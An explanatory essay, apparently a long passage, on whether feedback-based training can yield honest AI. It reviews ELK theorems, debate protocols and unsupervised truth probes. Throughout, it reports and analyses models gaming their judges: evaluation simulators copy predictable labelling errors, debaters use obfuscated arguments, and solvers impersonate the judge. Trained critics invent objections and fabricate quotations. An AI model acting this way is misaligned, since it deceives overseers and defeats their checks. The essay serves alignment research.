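Lemma 1 in the paper concerns training methods that may output any agent that is optimal in training. If the environment is ambiguous in this way, such a method may output an agent that misgeneralises. To prove this, take an agent that is optimal for Ũ everywhere. In training, whatever is optimal for Ũ is also optimal for U, so the agent earns the full reward and the method may output it. In the new circumstances, the agent still pursues Ũ and does very badly on U.

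### Two theorems about the judge

Friedl and colleagues apply this to honesty by adding the judge to the diagram. The judge makes a best guess, E, at the true answer, Y. The model gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise.

Theorem 5.1 concerns a judge who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the model can see, the most probable verdict of the judge differs from the most probable truth:

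$$\arg\max_y P(E=y \mid \text{inputs}) \neq \arg\max_y P(Y=y \mid \text{inputs})$$

When the judge makes predictable errors, an agent gets more reward by matching the judge than by saying what it believes. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, meaning that it predicts what the judge will conclude and answers accordingly. Similarly, a referee graded by a video review with predictable errors scores higher by matching the review than by calling what they saw.

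The paper gives the example of a model that learns to label code from an engineer's verdicts. To use invented numbers, suppose the training set has 1,000 pieces of code and the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, which appears in 10 of them. An honest model that spots every bug scores 990, and an evaluation simulator scores 1,000. The reward gap is −0.01 per question, which favors the simulator. If the engineer instead made random mistakes on 5% of the code, the truth would still be the best prediction of every label, and both models would average 950.

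Theorem 5.2 removes the mistakes from training. It assumes that the judge is always right there, but wrong in some other circumstances. Two goals then fit the training data:

$$U = 1 \text{ if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y, \qquad \tilde U = 1 \text{ if } D = E$$

Here D is the model's answer. In training, the judge's verdict always matches the most probable truth, so the same answers are optimal for both U and Ũ. Where the judge errs, the honest answer is optimal for U, while the judge's wrong answer is optimal for Ũ. By Lemma 1, a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator.

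Suppose the engineer labels all 1,000 of the code model's training examples correctly, and both models score 1,000. The developers then use the model on 100 new programs. Twenty of them have a bug that the engineer can't detect, which appears only when two processes happen to run in a certain order. An honest model capable of finding the bug flags all 20, and the evaluation simulator approves them. If the engineer graded this batch as a test, the simulator would score 100 and the honest model 80, so testing with the same judge would favour the wrong model.

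Economists know of auctions in which bidders do best by revealing what an object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why these methods don't carry over to training a model. An auction gives people with fixed goals a reason to be honest on the spot, since the winner gets the object. Training has to shape the model's goals so that it stays honest later, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

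### How much do the theorems prove?

According to the paper's abstract, no feedback-based training strategy that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent with certainty. The theorem behind this claim applies only to strategies that are indifferent between robustly capable agents. By the paper's definition, a strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, training may output either one.

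This assumption contains much of the conclusion, because developers who can't rule out either agent can't be certain of getting the honest one. Beyond that, the theorem shows that even flawless labels don't rule out the evaluation simulator. But gradient descent might reliably settle on the direct translator even when the reward depends only on answers. If developers knew this, their strategy would no longer be indifferent, and the theorem wouldn't apply to them.

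The theorem also doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is. The proof holds whether the chance of getting an evaluation simulator is one in a million or close to certain. A tie in reward is no reason to expect even odds, though *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that the model might "just flip a coin" when the labels contain no mistakes. The original ELK argument has the same limit by design, since the breaker only has to describe a plausible case of failure. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists that works even in the worst case.

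The paper also assumes that the developers and the model divide the world into the same variables. In the vault example, the predictor would have a variable for "diamond". Dropping this assumption would probably make honesty harder to guarantee, so the assumption doesn't weaken the negative result much. But because of it, the paper's definition of honesty doesn't cover a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question refers to something missing from the model's picture of the world.

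*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* disputes the common idea that the evaluation simulator's goal is to look good to people. With perfect labels, working out the answer seems a simpler goal than predicting what people think, which takes the same reasoning plus an extra step. On this view, the main danger is a reporter that works out answers itself without using the predictor. It has been trained only on questions that people can answer, so it won't be able to answer much harder ones.

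This is a good reason to doubt that training teaches a model to please its judge when the labels are perfect. But it doesn't show that training favors honesty, because a reporter that reasons for itself can also match every training label. If it reasons as people do, it will also say the fake diamond is real. Whether this is dishonest depends on whose belief counts. The reporter alone is honest but mistaken, while the system as a whole has worked out that the diamond is gone and says it's there.

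### Feedback on the model's internals

The theorems do not rule out guaranteeing honesty with feedback that depends on more than answers and labels. If developers could read a model's beliefs directly, they could train it on difficult code that they have no reliable label for, and reward it for saying what it believes. The evaluation simulator would then lose reward whenever its belief differed from the judge's likely verdict.

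There is some evidence that models contain usable signals of this kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading, and in which researchers found truth-related patterns without labels.

Access to the internals is not enough, however, because the developers also need to know which internal signal is the belief. The reporter in the vault example can already read all of the predictor's calculations, yet training may still produce the evaluation simulator. If the developers pick the signal that best matches correct labels, they might pick one that tracks what a person would think, since it would match those labels equally well.

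Attempts to detect the evaluation simulator by its structure face a similar difficulty. Some entries to the Alignment Research Center's competition for ELK solutions relied on the idea that a reporter which simulates people should be useful for other tasks that involve predicting people. The center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, a simulator whose inner workings are so obscure that it does badly on those tasks. The test then can't distinguish it from a direct translator.

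### A reason to expect the honest solution

Developers could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by showing that their training method tends to produce honest agents rather than dishonest ones that earn the same reward. This would help with imperfect labels too. Theorem 5.1 is about agents that earn the highest possible reward, and a method with a strong enough tendency toward honesty might never produce an agent that copies rare labelling mistakes to earn the last fraction of a percent of reward. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to learn the honest reporter, developers can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. They also suggest penalising an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative, and having AI critics point out how a confident label might be wrong.

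Harris and colleagues try to influence which solution the model learns by describing the judge's reliability in every training prompt. After training, they describe an ideal judge that the model has never encountered. In one experiment, a small model had to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing. The value of s was between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt indicated how easily the judge was swayed.

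If the values of s were spread evenly over this range, agreeing with a wrong answer also earned 1 on average. A model that didn't know s therefore earned the same average reward either way, and training hardly changed it. Its false-positive rate was 47.4% before training and averaged 47.9% over nine runs afterwards. When the model was trained with accurate descriptions of the judge, and then given a description of a judge who couldn't be swayed at all, the rate averaged 21.6%. But the model learned to follow the descriptions in only six of the nine runs and stayed sycophantic in the other three.

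The descriptions can break a tie in training, but they can't determine how the model will respond to a judge outside the range it has seen. Many rules fit the rewards for s between 0.5 and 1.5 but lead to different behavior at s = 0. The method works only if the model extrapolates as the developers intend, and the three failed runs show that they can't yet count on this even for simple sums.

### Can an objective have only one honest optimum?

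*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of model, called Scientist AI. The researchers would train it to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and would change the training data to separate facts from claims.

Most text would enter the data only as a record that someone said something. A separate factual format would be reserved for direct measurements, proven theorems, computed results, and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. The model has to explain why they say it, which includes estimating the probability that the Earth is flat. A group with a false belief explains the data better than a flat Earth does, so the model needn't rate the claim as likely, however many people repeat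 it. Users would then ask their questions in the factual format to get the model's estimate of what is true rather than what a person would say.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a prior (the model's starting probabilities). According to *Latent Coherence* (2026), only the posterior minimises the training objective. In theory, then, honesty does strictly better than dishonesty here instead of tying with it.

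But the proposal depends partly on the prior. If two readings of the factual format, "this is true" and "careful experts would accept this", fit all of the data equally well, the data can't change their relative probability, so the prior still determines it. Bengio describes the ideal predictor as one that fits the data and has a short description. The proposal therefore still relies on a preference among solutions that fit equally well, although it makes that preference part of the objective. Friedl and colleagues note that their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI.

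In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the method doesn't fully solve the problem. He imagines a model that classifies statements as true, false or unknown, and that learns only from statements whose truth is certain. He argues that, with enough data and computation, the worst it can do is answer "unknown" about something it knows, so its confident answers could be trusted. This would be enough to protect the diamond, because the developers could reject any plan unless the model was confident that the diamond would stay in the vault.

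The argument assumes that a model trained only on true statements won't become confidently wrong about new ones, and Theorem 5.2 is about this kind of failure. An evaluation simulator also gets every training example right, and is then confident that the fake diamond is real. Bengio answers that the model learns what factual statements mean from language as a whole, so the meaning should carry over to things nobody has observed. Asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out a drift in those meanings, and suggested designing tests for it.

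## Does debate make honesty win, or only draw?

An evaluation simulator can be rewarded for a wrong answer because nobody shows the judge what is wrong with it. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge and training rewards the winner, so each has an incentive to show the judge the flaws in the other's answer. Honesty wins if the opponent can always find the flaw in a dishonest answer, but the debate may end in a draw if the opponent can detect that there is a flaw without being able to locate it.

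### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though the two answers may be the same. They take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can ask for an answer without running a debate.

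One of the paper's examples, given here with small numbers, shows how a weak judge can settle a hard question. Suppose a debater claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The debater has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and because the two counts must add up to 170, at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half in the same way, and so on. After about ten rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

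The liar loses this debate if the opponent can count the primes in every range. Irving and colleagues prove that, with debaters of unlimited computing power, a fast judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for experiment. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

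In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Debate therefore avoids the worst problem with the two code reviewers in the first section, who earned more in a dishonest equilibrium than in the honest one. But a dishonest strategy may still earn exactly as much as an honest one.

### How a hidden flaw forces a draw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate.

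Their illustration uses a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters know from a quick calculation, the Miller-Rabin test, that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime. It splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into, say, ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but neither knows which. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the dishonest one splits it into ten smaller ranges, and the honest debater has the same problem again.

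The honest debater can offer its own argument, a proof that the Miller-Rabin test works. The dishonest debater then replies that this proof also has an error somewhere, which it can't locate. The judge now sees two long arguments, each with an alleged hidden error. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

This is a near-tie. With ten claims in each round and three rounds of random challenges, the debate reaches the false claim once in 1,000 runs. If a win is worth 1 point, a debater earns 0.999 points on average for lying and 1 for telling the truth, a gap of 0.001. The dishonest debater would typically win hundreds of debates before losing one.

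Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor proves nothing when factors are hard to find. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they saw no obvious way to tell these from honest arguments. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, and argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible false claims to support almost anything.

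*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a research agent trained by debate is safe. It defines honesty as giving correct answers, and describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. One of its requirements is that, when both debaters play their best strategies, there should be "no dishonest answer that would give them higher reward". This allows a dishonest answer to earn the same reward as an honest one. The safety argument also depends on a stronger condition, that the agent is wrong on only a small share of questions in every approximate equilibrium. If an obfuscated wrong answer draws with a correct one, the debate can meet the first requirement and still have equilibria with many wrong answers.

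Debaters can avoid the problem by writing out every step of their argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules for such debates under which the debater arguing for the correct answer always has a higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. However, the full argument may be enormous. For a large change to a program, it would include documentation that answers every plausible objection to every piece of code.

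### Making the liar find the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to keep debates short without letting obfuscated arguments force a draw. Three new co-authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The account below uses the corrected version of July 2026.

One debater, the prover, states an answer and breaks the argument for it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

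The estimator never has to find the flaw. In the example with the secret factors, it can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor while remaining certain that one of them does. The prover earns reward only by pointing to an estimate that is wrong in a particular direction. Suppose it picks a range, says 10% is too high, and the truth comes out. It gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time. Not knowing the factor now keeps the prover from averaging more than zero.

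This freedom for the estimator could also defeat a true argument. If the conclusion depends on every subclaim being right, the estimator can lower each probability by an amount too small to matter and still make the conclusion look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if

$$P(\text{conclusion wrong}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. A low ρ means a robust argument.

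Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If someone chose 17 at random and falsified them, each of the 66 would have only about a 26% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is about 4. In a proof with 100 steps that must all hold, a single error at a random step ruins the proof, but each step has only a 1% chance of being the wrong one, so ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

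### What does the honest prover earn?

The reward at stake grows by a factor of ρ each round, which stops a dishonest estimator from splitting a large error into many small ones. Suppose that ρ is 4 and the estimator gives a true claim a probability of only 50%. The honest prover says that this is too low. If the estimator then gives accurate probabilities for the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true, and the prover collects reward for an error of 0.5. The estimator can postpone this by lowering the subclaims' probabilities too, but stability means that at least one of them must then be off by 0.125 or more. The prover picks that one, and because the stakes are now four times higher, an error of 0.125 carries the same penalty as an error of 0.5 did in the previous round. The estimator can't postpone the penalty past the last round, when a human judges the claim.

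The paper's main result, Theorem 6.1, gives a lower bound for an honest prover and an upper bound for any prover, in a debate of depth d:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{honest}}] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{any}}] \le \frac{P(\text{correct})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

The lower bound holds on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. The upper bound applies to the average over questions. For every prover strategy, some estimator with somewhat more computing power keeps the prover's average payoff within this bound. The error term η shrinks as the estimator gets more computation, but halving η takes about four times as much.

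With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, an honest prover is guaranteed only 1/256 of a point, about 0.0039, although the last round alone can award up to 1 point. A prover that is always wrong gets at most η, so honesty is strictly better if η is small enough. A prover that is right 90% of the time gets at most about 0.0035 plus η, so always being right guarantees an advantage of only about 0.0004 minus η.

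For an unstable argument, the upper bound still holds, so a false claim can't earn much reward. But the lower bound doesn't hold, so the theorem no longer ensures that a true claim earns more. Buhl and colleagues describe this as safe but not useful, since the protocol doesn't answer such questions. In training, true and false answers may therefore earn equal reward again.

### Why the prover has to commit first

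The estimator that defeats a dishonest prover depends on how the prover lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the other player then chooses its best reply. They prove in Theorem 6.2 that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the prover answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly.

Because the payoffs are small, the players must optimize them very precisely. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the theorem guarantees more than 95% correct answers only if both players are within about 0.00004 points of their best possible payoffs. The prover must also have a suitable argument on all but about one question in 25,600.

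Whether training can get this close is uncertain. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the questions debate is meant for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the estimator stays close to its best reply. Buhl and colleagues add that the debaters might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward, and that nobody yet knows how to rule this out.

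### A protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for the same class of stable arguments and describes honesty as a dominant strategy in it. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does. Neither side has to commit first, and the guarantee applies to each question, not just to an average.

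The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must support the main claim. The opponent, called the critic, can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if that is true, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by a formula, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, a person checks the one remaining claim.

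The formula uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which turns out to be the same ρ as in the definition of stability. Give each subclaim i a weight t, and call a set of subclaims B critical if errors in exactly those subclaims would overturn the conclusion. Then

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every critical } B$$

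In the example with 99 papers, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. The critic picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, and doesn't need to know which papers the prover has misreported. If the prover's conclusion is false, its false subclaims form a critical set with a weight of at least 1, so the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

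The prover then has to defend a false subclaim in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the critic catches a false claim with a probability of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

For ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, this is 1/64. A prover with a true claim and a stable argument wins every run, so if a win earns 1 point, the gap in expected score between a true claim and a false one is at least 1/64. Developers can widen the gap by repeating the debate. The chance that a false claim wins all n runs is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 1% after 293 runs. If the prover has to win all 293 to earn its point, the gap rises to about 0.99.

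The table shows how both guarantees weaken with depth when ρ is 4.

| Depth | Honest prover's guaranteed payoff in prover-estimator debate | Chance per run of catching a false claim under Li and colleagues' rules | Runs needed to cut the chance of escape below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | at least 1/4 | 17 |
| 3 | 1/256 | at least 1/64 | 293 |
| 5 | 1/4,096 | at least 1/1,024 | 4,714 |

No rule of the same kind can do much better. Li and colleagues prove that any method that uses human judgement only by asking questions needs a number of questions proportional to ρ^d. With ρ = 4, a depth of d = 3 and an error rate of 1%, such a method needs at least 63 questions. Their own protocol needs 293, one per run.

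Honesty is only weakly dominant for the prover. If the critic always picked true subclaims, a lying prover would win every run, just as an honest one would. The gap of 1/64 depends on the critic following the prescribed probabilities.

The result also depends on the honest argument being stable. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, and the prover has no other argument for it. If the prover reports this honestly, the critic points out that a single error would overturn the majority, and the prover loses. If the prover falsely says that 66 papers support the claim, the argument passes the sensitivity check. In a one-round debate, the critic then picks one of the 16 misreported papers only 24% of the time. The dishonest argument scores 0.76 points on average and the honest one scores zero, even though both reach the correct conclusion. Repeating the debate 17 times lowers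 the dishonest argument's average score below 0.01, so the two arguments nearly tie at zero.

### The critic gains nothing by conceding

When the prover is right, the critic has no incentive to be honest. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a prover with a true claim and a stable argument always wins. The critic gets nothing whether it picks subclaims by the formula or attacks a subclaim it knows is true, and it would get nothing for conceding if the rules allowed that. Repeating the debate doesn't help, because every run ends the same way. The critic also lacks this incentive in any other debate where the prover can't lose and the critic is rewarded only for winning.

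Prover-estimator debate partly avoids this by scoring a probability. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, an estimator that opens by giving a true claim a probability of 90% instead of 100% loses at least 0.0012 points against an honest prover. But the proof doesn't ensure that errors in later rounds lower the estimator's score.

Barnes and Christiano point out that the score has to follow a proper scoring rule. If the judge simply picked the better answer, a debater who said 99.99% would win 98% of the time against an honest one who said 98%.

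A fallible judge breaks the critic's tie in favor of lying. An invented objection that convinces the judge even occasionally scores higher on average than a concession. A penalty for objecting could reverse this. Barnes and Christiano already deducted a small part of debaters' scores for choosing where a debate goes next, to stop them from going round in circles. With a penalty of 0.01 points, a critic would do better to concede to a correct prover, as long as invented objections fooled the judge less than 1% of the time. The penalty can't be much higher, though, because a critic that follows Li and colleagues' rules may win only one run in 64 against a false claim, or about 0.016 points on average. If the penalty were above that, the critic could do better by letting the false claim pass.

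### What happens when models train by debate?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't learn during training. The trained model wrote a solution as the solver, then responded to it as the critic. The judge then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was its share of the votes and the critic got the rest, so a 6–2 vote for the solver gave it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

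Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% when the solver faced the judge without a critic. A model rewarded directly for true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate mattered more after the peak, when accuracy stayed close to its highest level. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and it learned to add remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training.

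The two-point difference comes from four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical comparison is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also cut the learning rate by three quarters for debate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning might therefore explain part of the delay before the solver began to exploit the judge.

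The critic behaved as its incentives would suggest. Its usual prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but rarely by the end. A critic with a more adversarial prompt learned the same behaviour. Some objections pointed out real gaps, while others were about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. Objections about ambiguity seldom won a majority, but they sometimes won a few votes, and the critic earned reward for each vote.

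*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, reports that in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this, though a short critique may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

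The problem was worse with a weakened judge, which couldn't reason before voting and had to keep its response under 50 words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely said that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy considerably, nearly to the level of debate with the normal judge and no reply.

Kenton and colleagues also told the debaters to mislead the judge. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge was still inventing errors late in training. Training overrode the solver's prompt because the solver received more reward for correct answers, while the critic received no extra reward for honesty.

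The model was capable of being an honest critic. When the researchers used true labels to reward it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or hard to change. So even a critic with a strict incentive to support the truth may learn little from a poor judge.

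Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, and compare it to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. After training, developers keep only the solver's first reply. Together these points are a reasonable defence if the critic's habits stay in the critic's role, but the same network plays both roles, so the model developers keep has also practised making false accusations. The experiment measured the accuracy of final answers and didn't test whether this practice makes the model less honest elsewhere.

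In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment run at the same time. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The solver's accuracy rose to a level between those of a solver trained without a critic and one trained on true answers. But the judge got worse during training because it rejected more correct solutions. In debates with two critiques, the critic learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and wrong in its second, when the solver could no longer reply.

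The solver could keep improving because learning depends on differences in reward. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still earn more on average. Wells and colleagues blame the false critiques mainly on the rules, which give the critic no incentive to be honest and let it speak last. They suggest penalising critiques that the solver can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Their published curves come from a single random seed.

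The two experiments had different results on whether debate protects the judge. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training, and that Wells and colleagues limited the length of its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues' own model had more to learn about mathematics. Differences in the critic's limits, the judge and the number of turns could also matter, and neither study isolates the cause.

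It is also unclear how much the critic needs to be trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) finds that untrained debate reliably helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitates training by sampling many replies and keeping those that do best with the judge. Adding a critic stopped the solver from exploiting the judge, but optimising the critic as well brought only small, statistically insignificant gains. If that holds in real training, developers could leave the critic untrained, which would avoid rewarding it for inventing objections. However, in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, fixed critics did no better than no critic at all.

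## Does rewarding consistency single out the truth?

Debate still needs someone to check the last step of an argument. Some researchers have tried to do without a judge by relying on the fact that true beliefs are consistent with each other. If it's true that cats are mammals, it's false that they aren't, so a model that separates true statements from false ones should put one of these statements in each group. Developers could then search for consistent answers without knowing which ones are right. But many false sets of answers are also consistent.

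### A truth detector trained without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied this idea to a model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and runs the model on both versions. CCS then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the final word itself matters less. A small classifier, called a probe, turns the resulting activations for each version into a probability that the statement is true.

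Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

$$L = \big[p^+ - (1-p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+,\,p^-\}^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This includes 0.5 for both, so the second term penalises hedging and is zero only if one of the probabilities is 0. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 have a loss of 0.

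This formula doesn't use the right answer. Even so, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results suggested that CCS might recover accurate information stored in a model even when the model's outputs contradict it.

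### Every labelling gets a perfect score

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be so consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other way of dividing up the questions.

For their Theorem 1, take any rule h that gives each question a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. The rule can be correct, mistaken or random. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Substituting these into the two terms gives

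$$\big[h - (1-(1-h))\big]^2 = (h-h)^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h,\,1-h\}^2 = 0$$

Since h is 0 or 1, either h or 1 − h is 0, so the second term is zero. The loss can't be negative, so this probe is optimal. Its answer to each question, the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, is h.

There are 2³ = 8 ways to answer yes or no to three questions: whether cats are mammals (yes), whether 22 + 59 = 237 (no) and whether penguins can fly (no). All eight sets of answers have a loss of zero.

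| What the labels track | Cats | Sum | Penguins | Same labels, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | yes | no | no | no, yes, yes |
| Whether the question is about an animal | yes | no | yes | no, yes, no |
| The beliefs of someone who is bad at sums | yes | yes | no | no, no, yes |
| Nothing (the answer never changes) | yes | yes | yes | no, no, no |

With 20 questions, more than a million labellings tie.

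The last column shows a further problem. Exchanging p⁺ and p⁻ leaves both terms of the loss unchanged, so even a probe that separates true from false perfectly doesn't reveal which side is true. Burns and colleagues pointed this out, and in their evaluations they reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing the answers.

Theorem 2 covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Any probe can be changed to follow any labelling g without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, replacing both of its probabilities with 1 minus their value gives the answer that matches g. For instance, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The proof uses a corrected confidence term because the original checks only for probabilities near 0, not near 1.

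The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The probe in CCS is linear, so it can learn only labellings that the activations already represent in a simple way. Truth might be the most prominent of these, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS learns when the data has another prominent feature.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Their main experiments used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and the task was to say whether a film review was positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They then trained the probe 50 times, changing only the random starting values. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the runs, but not all, had instead learned to sort the prompts by their last word, with 100% accuracy.

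In the next experiment, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again assigned at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. So did two standard methods that find prominent patterns in data without using consistency. A probe trained on correct labels still worked well, so the information about the review was still in the activations.

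In a third version, the prompt didn't state Alice's view of the text in question but described her as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong answer whenever a text is about a company. On such texts, almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers and the rest gave the right topic. Farquhar and colleagues caution that these probes may not have found anyone's beliefs. In the film-review experiment, for example, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

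These models are old, and the trick did not work on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions until Alice had repeated her opinion several times. But the weakness remains. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and similar methods with Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on pairs of solutions to school maths problems. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suspect that the character's agreement had a larger effect because it is more salient to the model.

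### Training a model on labels that fit together

CCS reads a model without changing it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and trained models on labels chosen for their coherence. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of true/false labels the score

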